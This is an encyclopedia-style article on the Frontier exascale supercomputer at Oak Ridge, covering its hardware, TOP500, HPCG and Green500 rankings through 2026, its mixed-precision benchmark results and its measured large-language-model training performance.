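# The Frontier supercomputer: the first exascale system and its capability for AI

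## What Frontier is and how it is built

Frontier is a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The US Department of Energy owns it, and the laboratory's Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs large computers for outside researchers, operates it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the machine with processors from the chip maker AMD. In May 2022 Frontier became the first system on the TOP500 list to pass one exaflop/s, a billion billion calculations a second. Twice a year, the TOP500 ranks the fastest supercomputers among those whose operators submit results. Researchers use Frontier for AI work and for simulations of phenomena such as supernovas, reactor cores and turbulent fluids.

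### Purpose, cost and access

The U.S. Department of Energy ordered Frontier in May 2019 from Cray, a supercomputer company that HPE bought later that year. The department (2019) valued the contract at more than $600 million, including technology development. It promoted the machine for both simulation and AI, as a "second-generation AI system" after Summit, Oak Ridge's 2018 computer.

A 2008 study for DARPA, the US defence research agency, had argued that an exascale machine should have a thousand times the memory, storage and bandwidth of its predecessors. *Frontier: Exploring Exascale* (Atchley, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) explains that budgets had not grown a thousandfold, so the Department of Energy instead aimed for real applications to run 50 times faster than on its existing systems of about 20 petaflop/s, or to handle problems 50 times larger. It picked 30 programs from across the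 sciences to test this. Even with this more modest target, the team estimates that memory took over a quarter of Frontier's cost and storage about another 15%.

Only approved projects get time on the machine, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, and applicants have three routes:

- INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers and organisations, including companies, has 60% of the time, according to INCITE (2025).
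- ALCC, a yearly programme for projects that fit the department's mission, has up to 30%.
- The facility's director hands out the remaining 10%, mostly in small grants, at any time of year.

Awards come in node-hours. A node-hour is an hour's use of one of the roughly 9,800 computers, or nodes, that make up Frontier. INCITE expects awards for 2027 to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, though it will consider larger requests. Two million node-hours equal about eight and a half days of the whole machine. One of the 2026 awards that OLCF (2026) highlights, 470,000 node-hours for a study of the gas between galaxies, equals two days of the whole machine. A team that wanted to train a large AI model on Frontier would have to fit the training into a grant of this kind, even though the hardware could do much more in a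 year.

### Units and number formats

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers with a fractional part. Amounts of computation, such as the total needed to train a model, are measured in FLOP, and speeds are measured in FLOP per second. A teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP per second, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Scientific simulation usually needs double precision (FP64), which uses 64 bits, because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. Machine-learning programs tolerate much more rounding and sometimes use as few as 16 bits (OLCF, 2022). Of the two 16-bit formats common in AI, FP16 keeps more digits and BF16 covers a wider range of values. A chip can do several low-precision operations in the time one double-precision operation takes, so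 a speed in exaflop/s means little unless the number format is also given.

A supercomputer's speed can be given as peak or sustained performance. Peak performance is calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per clock tick and by the clock rate. Sustained performance is measured on a real task and is nearly always lower.

### The GPU

Over 99% of Frontier's arithmetic capacity is in its GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Frontier uses AMD's MI250X, which joins two pieces of silicon, called graphics compute dies (GCDs), in one package. Each GCD has 110 compute units and 64 GB of its own fast memory. Programmers treat each GCD as a separate GPU, so counts of Frontier's GPUs can differ by a factor of two. The 37,632 GPUs reported in HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise ushers in new era* (2022)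 are whole packages.

Each compute unit contains vector units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and matrix cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers together. For a whole MI250X, the vector units' peak in double precision (FP64) is 220 compute units × 64 numbers at a time × 2 operations (a multiplication and an addition) × 1.7 billion clock cycles a second, or 47.9 teraflop/s. The matrix cores' FP64 peak is twice that. In FP16 and BF16, they reach 383 teraflop/s according to AMD, or 191.5 per GCD. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so the relevant peak for AI is 191.5 teraflop/s per GCD.

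Those figures assume the chip's highest clock rate and arithmetic units that never wait for data. Atchley and colleagues timed large matrix multiplications on a single GCD and measured 111.2 teraflop/s in FP16, or 58% of peak, even though no data had to travel to another chip.

Frontier's MI250X GPUs lack the 8-bit floating-point formats (FP8) of newer AI chips. AMD's *Data types and precision support* (2025) lists FP64, FP32, FP16, BF16 and 8-bit integers as the formats their matrix cores support. AMD added FP8 to the matrix cores only in the next generation, the MI300 series. On the MI300X, FP8 doubles the FP16 peak from 1,307 to 2,615 teraflop/s, according to AMD's data sheet. On Frontier's GPUs, 8-bit integers save memory but have the same peak rate as FP16, 383 trillion operations a second.

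OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* recommends BF16 over FP16, the other 16-bit format, for machine learning. The MI250X turns the smallest FP16 values into zero, which stops training from converging with some models.

### Nodes, cabinets and cooling

A Frontier node has one 64-core AMD EPYC CPU and four MI250X packages, which contain eight GCDs in total. The CPU has 512 GB of ordinary memory, and the GCDs have a total of 512 GB of fast memory. The combined bandwidth of the GPU memory is 64 times that of the CPU memory, compared with 16 times on Summit. Atchley and colleagues expect most users to keep their data on the GPUs and move it to the CPU as little as possible. HPE's designers planned for this by attaching the node's four network cards to the GPU packages, whereas older designs attach them to the CPU.

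Two nodes share a blade, and 64 blades fill an HPE Cray EX cabinet. A full cabinet weighs 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes) and supplies up to 400 kilowatts, according to OLCF's *Frontier's Architecture*. Its 512 GPU packages can draw 287 kilowatts of that, at AMD's maximum of 560 watts each. Air could not easily remove so much heat from so small a space, and the MI250X package requires water cooling anyway. Liquid runs through the blades and takes heat directly from the processors, GPUs and network switches.

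To house Frontier, Oak Ridge installed larger water pipes and two cooling towers, and laid more than 4,500 new floor tiles to bear the machine's weight, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge upgrades data center*. OLCF gives the data centre a power usage effectiveness of 1.03, which means that cooling and other overheads add only about 3% to the electricity the computers use.

### Links and network

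Data moves more slowly the further it has to go. The table gives the peak speed of each link in Frontier beside the speed that Atchley and colleagues measured. All speeds except the memory figure are for one direction.

| Link | Peak (GB/s) | Measured (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| GCD to its own memory | 1,635 | 1,285 to 1,374 |
| GCD to the other GCD in the same MI250X | 200 | 145.5 |
| GCD to a GCD in another MI250X of the node | 50 or 100 | 37.5 or 74.9 |
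| CPU to one GCD | 36 | 25.5 |
| Network card to other nodes | 25 | 3 to 17.5 |

Each node has four network cards with a combined peak of 100 GB/s. Two GCDs share each card, so each GCD gets 12.5 GB/s, about 1/130 of its memory bandwidth. A model too large for one GCD has to exchange data over these links as it trains, and how developers split the model affects training speed.

Frontier's network is HPE's Slingshot, an extended form of Ethernet, arranged in a "dragonfly" layout. The compute nodes form 74 groups of 128. All the switches within a group connect directly to one another, and every group has direct cables to every other, so a message needs at most three hops between switches. This layout takes about half the ports and cables of the network in Summit, where nearly every pair of nodes could communicate at the same speed. HPE chose it to save money for other parts, but it provides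 less capacity between groups. The nodes of one group can together send 12.8 TB/s into the network, but only 7.3 TB/s can leave the group.

This is why the last row of the table has such a wide range. Traffic inside a group reached about 17.5 GB/s per card, but the rate fell to about 3 GB/s when all traffic had to cross between groups. When every node sent data to every other node, each reached 30 to 32 GB/s, compared with a theoretical 100 GB/s. The scheduling software packs a small job into one group where it can and spreads a large job evenly over many groups.

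Slingshot does better at preventing one user's traffic from slowing another's. In one test, 7,520 nodes flooded the network with traffic while 1,880 others measured their own communication performance. With eight processes per node, the normal arrangement, the results were practically the same as without the added traffic. With 32 per node, average performance was 1.2 to 1.6 times worse.

### Storage

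Each node has two 1.92 TB solid-state drives, which a job can use as scratch space, such as for holding training data close to the GPUs. All nodes also share a file system, Orion, with 679 petabytes on hard disks and a faster flash layer of 11.5 petabytes. For large files, the Oak Ridge team measured 4.9 TB/s reading from Orion and 4.3 TB/s writing to it. OLCF's fact sheet lists a write speed of more than 35 TB/s for the drives inside the nodes and 5 TB/s for Orion. HPE's announcement of the same date mistakenly lists the 35 TB/s figure for Orion.

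Fast writing to storage matters because parts fail often in a machine of this size, and a long job has to save its state regularly so that it can restart. In 2023 Atchley and colleagues put the time between failures at not much more than four hours, with memory and power supplies as the leading causes. They estimated that Orion can write about 776 terabytes, roughly 15% of all the GPU memory, in three minutes.

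### Peak performance of the whole machine

HPE delivered Frontier with 9,408 nodes. Each node has eight GCDs, so the system has 75,264. Multiplying that number by AMD's peak rates gives the following totals.

| Format | Per GCD (teraflop/s) | 75,264 GCDs (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, vector units | 23.9 | 1.8 |
| FP64, matrix cores | 47.9 | 3.6 |
| FP16 or BF16, matrix cores | 191.5 | 14.4 |

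OLCF usually gives the double-precision peak as 2 exaflop/s. This matches neither FP64 row, but it does match the rate of 26.5 teraflop/s per GCD in OLCF's training slides, *Frontier System Architecture* (2023). The official peak on TOP500's *Frontier* page rose 22%, from 1,686 petaflop/s in 2022 to 2,056 in November 2024. The listed number of cores rose by only 4%, so most of the increase came from a higher assumed rate per node, not new hardware. About 2 exaflop/s is a fair round figure for double precision, and the FP16 peak is about seven times as high.

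### How many nodes and cores

The TOP500 gives Frontier 9,066,176 "cores", a total that counts CPU cores and GPU compute units alike, though the two are very different. Each node counts as 944 cores: the 64 cores of its CPU plus the 880 compute units of its eight GCDs. The count for a small Oak Ridge test system confirms this. TOP500's *Frontier TDS* page lists it with 120,832 cores, exactly 944 for each of the 128 nodes in one cabinet.

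Dividing Frontier's total core count by 944, the number per node, gives 9,604 nodes, 196 more than the 9,408 in most descriptions. OLCF's *Frontier supercomputer hits new highs in third year of exascale* (2024) reports that about 400 nodes previously used to develop and test exascale software joined the main system in 2024. The current user guide lists 77 cabinets of 128 nodes, or 9,856 in all, although some of the facility's other documents still give the original 74 cabinets.

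The figure of 9,604 is lower than 9,856 because the TOP500 total seems to cover only the nodes used in the ranking test, High Performance Linpack (HPL). OLCF says the 2024 run used 9,500 nodes, presumably a rounded number. The earlier entries fit this reading, since their core counts imply 9,248 nodes in 2022 and 9,216 in 2023, when 9,408 were installed. With all 9,856 nodes, Frontier has 78,848 GCDs, which raises its FP16 peak from 14.4 to 15.1 exaflop/s.

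## The 2022 speed record, later rankings and power use

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by one test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), which measures how fast a machine can solve a very large set of linear equations in double precision. Frontier is known as the first exascale machine because of its HPL score. Its place in the Green500 also depends partly on that score, since the Green500 ranks the same systems by HPL speed per watt.

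### How HPL works

HPL solves n equations with n unknowns. The equations are "dense", meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation. The machine's operators choose n, and the program fills in the coefficients with random numbers. It then works as follows:

1. It removes the first unknown from every equation but one, by subtracting a suitable multiple of that equation from each of the others. It repeats this for the next unknown with the equations that remain, and so on. At each step it picks the equation with the largest coefficient for the unknown in question, which keeps rounding errors small.
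2. The last equation now contains a single unknown. The program solves it and works backwards to find the rest.
3. It puts the answers into the original equations and checks that the error is within a set limit.
4. It divides the number of FLOP by the time taken.

Elimination accounts for nearly all the operations. Removing the k-th unknown changes about (n − k)² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. The total over all n unknowns is about (2/3)n³ FLOP.

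Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the TOP500, give n, the number of equations, as 24,837,120 for Frontier's best run. Solving them takes about 1.02 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.1 hours at the recorded speed of 1.353 exaflop/s. At 8 bytes each, the coefficients fill 4.9 petabytes, nearly all the GPU memory of the nodes in the run. Operators choose such a large n because the arithmetic grows with n³ and the data only with n², so the GPUs can do more work on each number they fetch. In this run they did more than 16 million FLOP per coefficient.

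HPL handles the unknowns in blocks, so most of its arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, as in neural network training. A good score also requires thousands of GPUs to work together on one job for hours, as does a large training run. But HPL uses double precision throughout, so two machines with the same score can differ severalfold in 16-bit speed, which matters more for AI.

### The debut in May 2022

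Frontier entered the TOP500 list on 30 May 2022 with 1.102 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). This was 2.5 times the 442 petaflop/s of Fugaku, a computer at the RIKEN research centre in Kobe, Japan, that had led the list for two years. Frontier also used less power than Fugaku, at 21.1 megawatts compared with 29.9, according to TOP500's *June 2022* (2022).

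HPE and Oak Ridge barely met the deadline. They were still assembling and testing the machine, and their first HPL results fell short of an exaflop/s, according to insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022). The Slingshot network was rumoured to be the cause, although both organisations said it was working well. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's compilers, told insideHPC that the engineers "knew it was a bug and they knew they would eventually find it". He considered some instability normal in a new machine because HPL stresses all the components at once.

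The Department of Energy had planned for Aurora, an Intel machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, to be its first exascale system, but Intel was late with the processors and Frontier was first instead.

### The dispute over "first"

The TOP500 called Frontier "the first true exascale machine". On the same day, insideHPC pointed out that, by many accounts, China already had two exascale systems running, one of them for more than a year. Their operators had not submitted either system to the TOP500.

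Frontier can claim to be the first exascale system because its operators published a result that others could check and compare. They ran a standard test in a stated number format, and the TOP500's compilers reviewed the submission. The two Chinese machines had no such entry.

Frontier's title is open to dispute because the TOP500 covers only machines whose operators choose to take part. China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois do not, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) still described China as having several unlisted exascale-class systems. China had 173 systems on the list when Frontier arrived and 18 in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500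 ranking* (2026).

LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place in June 2026 with twice Frontier's original score. It shows that China can build exascale computers, but the list gives its installation year as 2025, so it doesn't show whether China had one in 2022.

Whether a system counts as exascale also depends on the number format. Before Frontier appeared, Fugaku had scored about 2 exaflop/s on a mixed-precision test now called HPL-MxP. TOP500 said Fugaku could be called an exascale system because its theoretical peak was above an exaflop/s. Its peak can be that high only in lower precision, since its listed double-precision peak is 537 petaflop/s.

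Frontier was the first machine on the TOP500 to pass one exaflop/s in double precision. It is much less certain that it was the first in the world, because Chinese machines reportedly reached that speed earlier and nobody has published the measurements that would settle the question.

### Scores and rankings since 2022

Oak Ridge has improved Frontier's score three times. The table shows each list on which Frontier's score or rank changed or another system passed one exaflop/s.

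| List | Frontier's HPL score (exaflop/s) | Frontier's rank | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 1.102 | 1 | Frontier replaces Fugaku |
| June 2023 | 1.194 | 1 | |
| June 2024 | 1.206 | 1 | Aurora reaches 1.012 |
| November 2024 | 1.353 | 2 | El Capitan enters in first place |
| November 2025 | 1.353 | 2 | JUPITER Booster reaches 1.000 |
| June 2026 | 1.353 | 3 | LineShine enters in first place with 2.198 |
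| November 2026 | 1.353 | 3 | |

Frontier led five TOP500 lists in a row, and Aurora was second on the fifth, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Frontier remains number one on fifth consecutive Top500 list*. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, then overtook Frontier. HPE also built El Capitan, using the same type of network and a newer AMD chip, the MI300A. Livermore later raised El Capitan's score to 1.809 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). JUPITER Booster, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, became the first listed exascale system outside the United States.

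TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes the Chinese machine as using 304-core CPUs and no GPUs. The top ten stayed the same in November 2026, when 27 new systems joined the list, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026).

Little of Frontier's improvement came from added hardware. Between June 2022 and November 2024 its score rose by 23%, but the core counts imply only 4% more nodes in the run. Each node therefore ran about 18% faster, while drawing about 12% more power (2.56 kilowatts, up from 2.28). Oak Ridge seems to have achieved part of the gain by running the same chips at higher power and the rest by improving software and tuning.

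Frontier's best run reached 66% of its listed peak, compared with 82% for JUPITER, 80% for LineShine, 64% for El Capitan and 51% for Aurora. These percentages are only a rough guide to how well each machine runs, because they depend on the peak rate its operators declare.

### A test closer to many simulations

The TOP500 also publishes results for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), a test on which every large machine is far slower than on HPL. Frontier sustains 14.05 petaflop/s on HPCG, about 1% of its HPL score.

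HPCG also solves linear equations, but "sparse" ones, in which almost all the coefficients are zero. Such equations arise when a simulation divides space into a grid and each point depends only on its neighbours, as when heat spreads through a block of metal. In HPCG's three-dimensional grid, each equation has at most 27 nonzero coefficients, one for the point itself and 26 for its neighbours. The program starts from a guess and improves it step by step, each time multiplying the whole table of coefficients by a list of current values.

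The GPUs spend most of this time waiting for data. They read a coefficient from memory, use it for one multiplication and one addition, and go on to the next. A rough calculation shows how much this costs:

- A coefficient takes up 8 bytes, and its position in the table typically another 4, so a GCD must read 12 bytes for every 2 FLOP.
- In the Oak Ridge team's tests, a GCD read between 1,285 and 1,374 GB/s from its own memory. At that speed it can do at most 214 to 229 billion FLOP per second, about 1% of its double-precision vector peak.
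- For the 75,264 GCDs with which HPE delivered Frontier, the limit comes to 16 or 17 petaflop/s.

The measured 14.05 petaflop/s is not far below this limit, so memory speed accounts for most of the gap between the two tests. HPCG also has to add up results from all the nodes repeatedly, and the GPUs wait while these sums cross the network.

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks LineShine first on HPCG with 22.00 petaflop/s, followed by El Capitan with 17.41. Fugaku is third with 16.00, ahead of Frontier, although its HPL score is only a third of Frontier's. Fugaku's processors have much faster memory relative to their arithmetic speed. Aurora scores 5.61 petaflop/s, and Jülich has not submitted a result for JUPITER.

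Training a large AI model is more like HPL, because large matrix multiplications use each number many times. Generating text for a single user is more like HPCG, because for every new word the GPUs have to read all the weights the model uses and do very little arithmetic with each. A high HPL score is therefore a poor guide to how fast a machine can run a trained model for a few users.

### Energy efficiency and the Green500

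The Green500 divides a system's HPL score by the electrical power it draws during the test. The result is in gigaflops per watt, or billions of FLOP per second for each watt.

In June 2022, Frontier TDS, the single-cabinet test system at Oak Ridge, ranked first in energy efficiency with about 62.7 gigaflops per watt. Frontier itself came second with 52.23. HPE announced at the time that Frontier was first, but only the test system held that rank. TOP500 also once misprinted Frontier's figure as 55.23, but dividing 1.102 exaflop/s by 21.1 megawatts gives 52.23.

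The two systems have the same kind of nodes, so the difference comes from size. In the 2022 tests, a Frontier TDS node did about 26% more work than a Frontier node while using about 5% more power. Frontier TDS reached 83% of its listed peak, compared with 65% for Frontier. In a machine with thousands of nodes, GPUs spend more time waiting for data from elsewhere while still using electricity. TOP500 notes that smaller systems generally have this advantage over larger ones with identical technology.

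The four most efficient systems on the June 2022 list all used Frontier's combination of processors. MN-3 in Japan, which had led the previous list, fell to fifth with 40.90 gigaflops per watt. Systems with newer chips have since overtaken Frontier. According to TOP500, Frontier TDS was 20th and Frontier 40th by June 2026, although Frontier's efficiency had risen to 54.98 gigaflops per watt. KAIROS, a small system in Toulouse with Nvidia's GH200 chips, led with 73.28. Frontier is about 444 times as fast as KAIROS and three-quarters as efficient.

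In *Green500*, Günsch (2026) reported no change in the top ten in November 2026. Frontier is unlikely to have moved far from 40th place, because the list had so few new systems.

The next table compares the five exascale systems, with their Green500 ranks from June 2026.

| System | HPL score (exaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Megawatts per exaflop/s | Green500 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 17 |
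| El Capitan | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 28 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 | 40 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 42.2 | 19.2 | 50 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 38.7 | 38.2 | below 100 |

The Department of Energy had long aimed for an exascale machine that would run on about 20 megawatts, equal to 50 gigaflops per watt. The 2008 DARPA study of exascale computing used the same figure and treated power as the hardest obstacle. Frontier met this target at its debut in 2022, using 19.1 megawatts per exaflop/s, and later became more efficient. Its total draw was 21.1 megawatts, above 20 because it ran faster than one exaflop/s. Aurora, which the department ordered for the same purpose, uses almost twice the target power per exaflop/s.

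A Green500 figure is based on a few hours of one test. Frontier's best run used about 52 megawatt-hours of electricity. Running at the same power for a year would use about 216 gigawatt-hours, but this is an upper estimate because few jobs keep the GPUs as busy as HPL does. The Green500 figure also leaves out most of the data centre's cooling and other overheads, which are small at Oak Ridge but can be far larger at a less efficient site.

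The rules define three levels of thoroughness for measuring power. Level 3 requires operators to measure the complete system throughout the run, while Level 2 lets them measure part of the system and scale the result up. Oak Ridge used Level 3 for Frontier TDS and Level 2 for Frontier, so small differences in efficiency between the two deserve some caution.

The ranking also leaves out the source of the electricity and the emissions from making the chips and building the machine. Few outsiders could work these out for a given system. *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* (2025) found that even the largest supercomputing sites do not report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual accounting standard.

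## Frontier's performance on AI arithmetic and language model training

HPL-MxP, a variant of HPL, resembles AI training more closely than HPL does because it does most of its arithmetic in low precision. Frontier reaches 11.4 exaflop/s on it, about four fifths of its FP16 peak. Language model training on Frontier reaches a much smaller share of peak, mostly between 22% and 41% in researchers' measurements, because it needs more communication between GPUs and its matrix multiplications are harder to run at full speed.

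### How HPL-MxP works

The test was known as HPL-AI until November 2022, according to insideHPC's *TOP500 Frontier Maintains Big Lead* (2022). Like HPL, it solves a very large set of dense linear equations, and the final answer has to be just as accurate. The rules published by HPL-AI divide the work into a low-precision factorisation and a double-precision refinement:

1. The program splits the table of coefficients, A, into two triangular tables, L and U, whose product is A. This is the same elimination as in HPL. The program works through A in blocks. It factorises a block on the diagonal in 32-bit precision (FP32), uses the result to calculate the blocks beside and below it, and multiplies those in 16-bit precision to update the rest of A.
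2. It solves the equations using L and U, one unknown at a time as in HPL. The answer is only approximate, since L and U contain rounding errors.
3. It puts the approximate answer into the original equations, in double precision, and calculates how far each one is from balancing.
4. It uses L and U again to turn these errors into a correction, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answer is accurate enough.

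The rules suggest computing the corrections with GMRES, a method that searches for the best combination of all the corrections so far. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) notes that GMRES sometimes succeeds where simpler refinement is very slow or never converges.

Refinement adds very little arithmetic. For n equations, checking an answer takes about 2n² FLOP, while factorising takes (2/3)n³. With 24.8 million equations, as in Frontier's best HPL run, one check would add about one eight-millionth to the total. The equations are also easier to solve than HPL's. The program makes the diagonal coefficients large compared with the others, so it can skip HPL's search for the largest coefficient at each step.

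The score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time, including refinement. Frontier's score of 11.4 exaflop/s therefore means it finished as quickly as a machine running ordinary HPL at that speed would have.

In *HPL-MxP*, Lockwood points out a weakness in this way of scoring. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the score on chips that support it, although the problem and the accuracy of the answer stay the same. Some operators began submitting 8-bit results around November 2025, and the organisers then changed the rules to require at least 16 bits. The change did not lower Frontier's score because its GPUs have no 8-bit floating-point format.

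### Frontier's scores and rank

In June 2022 TOP500 gave Frontier's first HPL-MxP score as 6.86 exaflop/s. The score rose to 7.94 that November and 9.95 in June 2023, according to TOP500's *Frontier Remains As Sole Exaflop Machine And Retains Top Spot*, and later to 11.4. That is a 66% improvement, compared with 23% on HPL. The hardware hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from software and tuning. Oak Ridge wrote its own program for the test, and Lu, Matheson and colleagues (2023) released it as open source.

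Frontier's 11.4 exaflop/s is an average of about 151 teraflop/s for each of the 75,264 GCDs HPE delivered, or 79% of a GCD's FP16 peak. That average is higher than researchers have measured on a single GCD with AMD's standard software. Atchley and colleagues got 111 teraflop/s in FP16, and *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) reports at most 125 in BF16. The Oak Ridge team's figure is probably higher because the team could choose matrix sizes and settings that suited the chip. The lower figures are better treated as typical results than as a limit of the hardware.

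The table gives selected results from TOP500 for June 2026. The last column compares each HPL-MxP score with the system's HPL score.

| System | HPL-MxP rank | HPL-MxP score (exaflop/s) | Multiple of HPL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| Aurora | 2 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 3 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 4 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | 5 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| CHIE-4 | 7 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

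The top three had the same scores in November 2026, according to Open Systems, a Russian trade publisher (2026).

LineShine is first on HPL but well behind Frontier on HPL-MxP, because it gains much less from low precision. CHIE-4, a SoftBank system in Japan with Nvidia's B200 chips, has a tenth of Frontier's HPL score and 29% of its HPL-MxP score. Chip makers now devote much more of each AI chip to low-precision arithmetic than AMD did in the MI250X, so the HPL ranking exaggerates Frontier's lead over newer AI systems.

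### What HPL-MxP has in common with AI training

HPL-MxP runs the same large matrix multiplications as HPL, but in the low precision that AI training uses. Frontier's result on it is good evidence that the system's GPUs can do this arithmetic quickly and for long periods.

The HPL-MxP result is also close to a best case because the benchmark's matrices are enormous, so for most of the run each GPU has plenty of arithmetic to do while data travels over the network. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora's speed stays high through the early stages, then falls as the remaining matrix shrinks and communication takes up more of the time. A language model's matrices are far smaller, and the GPUs have to exchange results at every layer. Training also involves steps that HPL-MxP leaves out, such as reading training data, updating the model and saving its state.

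Low precision helps much less when memory speed is the limit. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025) tested an exascale system on sparse equations like those in HPCG. Mixing single and double precision made solving them only 1.6 times faster. Halving the size of each number at most doubles how many numbers the GPU can read per second, however fast its matrix cores are.

### How much memory a large model needs

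A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The program runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the real text, and works backwards through the layers to calculate gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter. An optimiser uses the gradients to update the parameters before the next batch.

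Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule to estimate that training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Memory is a problem before speed is. The Oak Ridge team's minimum is 14 bytes for each parameter:

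- 6 bytes for the parameter itself, in a 32-bit copy for accuracy and a 16-bit copy for fast arithmetic
- 4 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the optimiser's record of earlier gradients

At 14 bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters need 14 terabytes of memory. Xu, Shafi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*, count 16 bytes per parameter, because the common Adam optimiser keeps two running records for each one. Both totals leave out the software's overhead and the intermediate results of each layer, which the program needs when it works backwards through the layers. Dash and colleagues put the full requirement at 24 terabytes.

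A GCD has 64 GB of memory, so 24 terabytes would fill at least 375 GCDs, or 47 nodes. Frontier has room for about 200 such models. Training one is difficult because each GCD can hold only a small part of it, and the GCDs have to exchange data constantly.

### Ways of dividing the work

Developers usually combine several methods of splitting up training:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. After each batch, the groups average their gradients so that all the copies stay the same.
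- **Tensor parallelism** divides the matrices within each layer among several GPUs. They have to combine their partial results at every layer, so this method needs fast links.
- **Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different GPUs, which pass their results along like workers on an assembly line. It needs less communication, but GPUs sit idle while the line fills and empties.
- **Sharded data parallelism** divides the stored parameters, gradients and optimiser records among GPUs that work on different data. The GPUs gather each layer's parameters just before they use them. ZeRO, a widely used version, has three stages. ZeRO-1 divides only the optimiser records, and ZeRO-3 divides everything, which saves the most memory but increases communication by half.

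To keep a pipeline busy, the program cuts each batch into many "micro-batches". With p stages and m micro-batches, the idle time is about (p − 1)/m of the working time. Dash and colleagues used 64 stages and 1,600 micro-batches for their trillion-parameter model, so idle time added about 4% to the length of each step. With only 64 micro-batches, it would have nearly doubled that length.

Researchers training language models on Frontier kept tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among several GCDs, within a node because the links between nodes are much slower. Even within a node, when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on eight GCDs, throughput fell as they divided each layer among more GCDs.

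### The 2023 Oak Ridge tests

Dash and colleagues were among the first to test very large language models on Frontier. Their work is now mainly of historical interest, since both the software and the typical sizes of training runs have moved on. They measured these speeds:

| Parameters | Teraflop/s per GCD | Share of FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 | 38.4% |
| 175 billion | 69.2 | 36.1% |
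| 1 trillion | 61.2 | 32.0% |

Memory bandwidth did not limit the GPUs during training. At its 16-bit peak, a GCD can do about 117 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from its own memory, and training did more than 180 FLOP per byte. HPCG does about one sixth of a FLOP per byte.

Each copy of the trillion-parameter model occupied 512 GCDs, with every layer split eight ways and the layers divided into 64 stages. The team then ran two, four and six copies at once, increasing the batch size in proportion. Speed per GCD stayed the same, or 100% weak scaling efficiency. The largest run, on 3,072 GCDs, therefore sustained about 188 petaflop/s.

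This result depends on very large batches. Each copy processed 1,600 text samples of about 2,000 tokens before sharing gradients. At the measured speed, that takes at least ten minutes. Exchanging the gradients takes about a second at the network's peak rate, or several seconds if the network is busy, so adding copies could hardly slow the run down.

However, batches cannot keep growing, because very large ones can stop a model from learning properly. Dash and colleagues knew of no open language model trained with a batch larger than 16 million tokens, and their six-copy test already used 19.7 million. They expected this limit on batch size to be a major obstacle to using a large part of Frontier for one model. In another test, they kept the batch at about 8,000 samples while adding GCDs, and efficiency was 87% on 3,072 GCDs.

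### Training on a larger part of the machine

Singh and colleagues went much further in 2025 with AxoNN, their open-source training software. It combines data parallelism with a method that arranges GPUs in a three-dimensional grid and divides every matrix multiplication among them. Many arrangements are possible, so AxoNN estimates the communication time of each and picks the most promising. It also starts transferring data for one layer while the GPUs are calculating another.

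The team increased the model's size along with the number of GCDs:

| GCDs | Parameters (billions) | Total speed (petaflop/s) | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 | 40 | 41.1% |
| 4,096 | 40 | 296 | 37.6% |
| 8,192 | 80 | 571 | 36.3% |
| 16,384 | 160 | 1,020 | 32.4% |
| 32,768 | 320 | 1,381 | 22.0% |

AxoNN reached a top speed of 1.381 exaflop/s on 4,096 nodes, a little under half the machine. This speed is not comparable to Frontier's HPL score, although the two figures are close, because AxoNN used 16-bit arithmetic.

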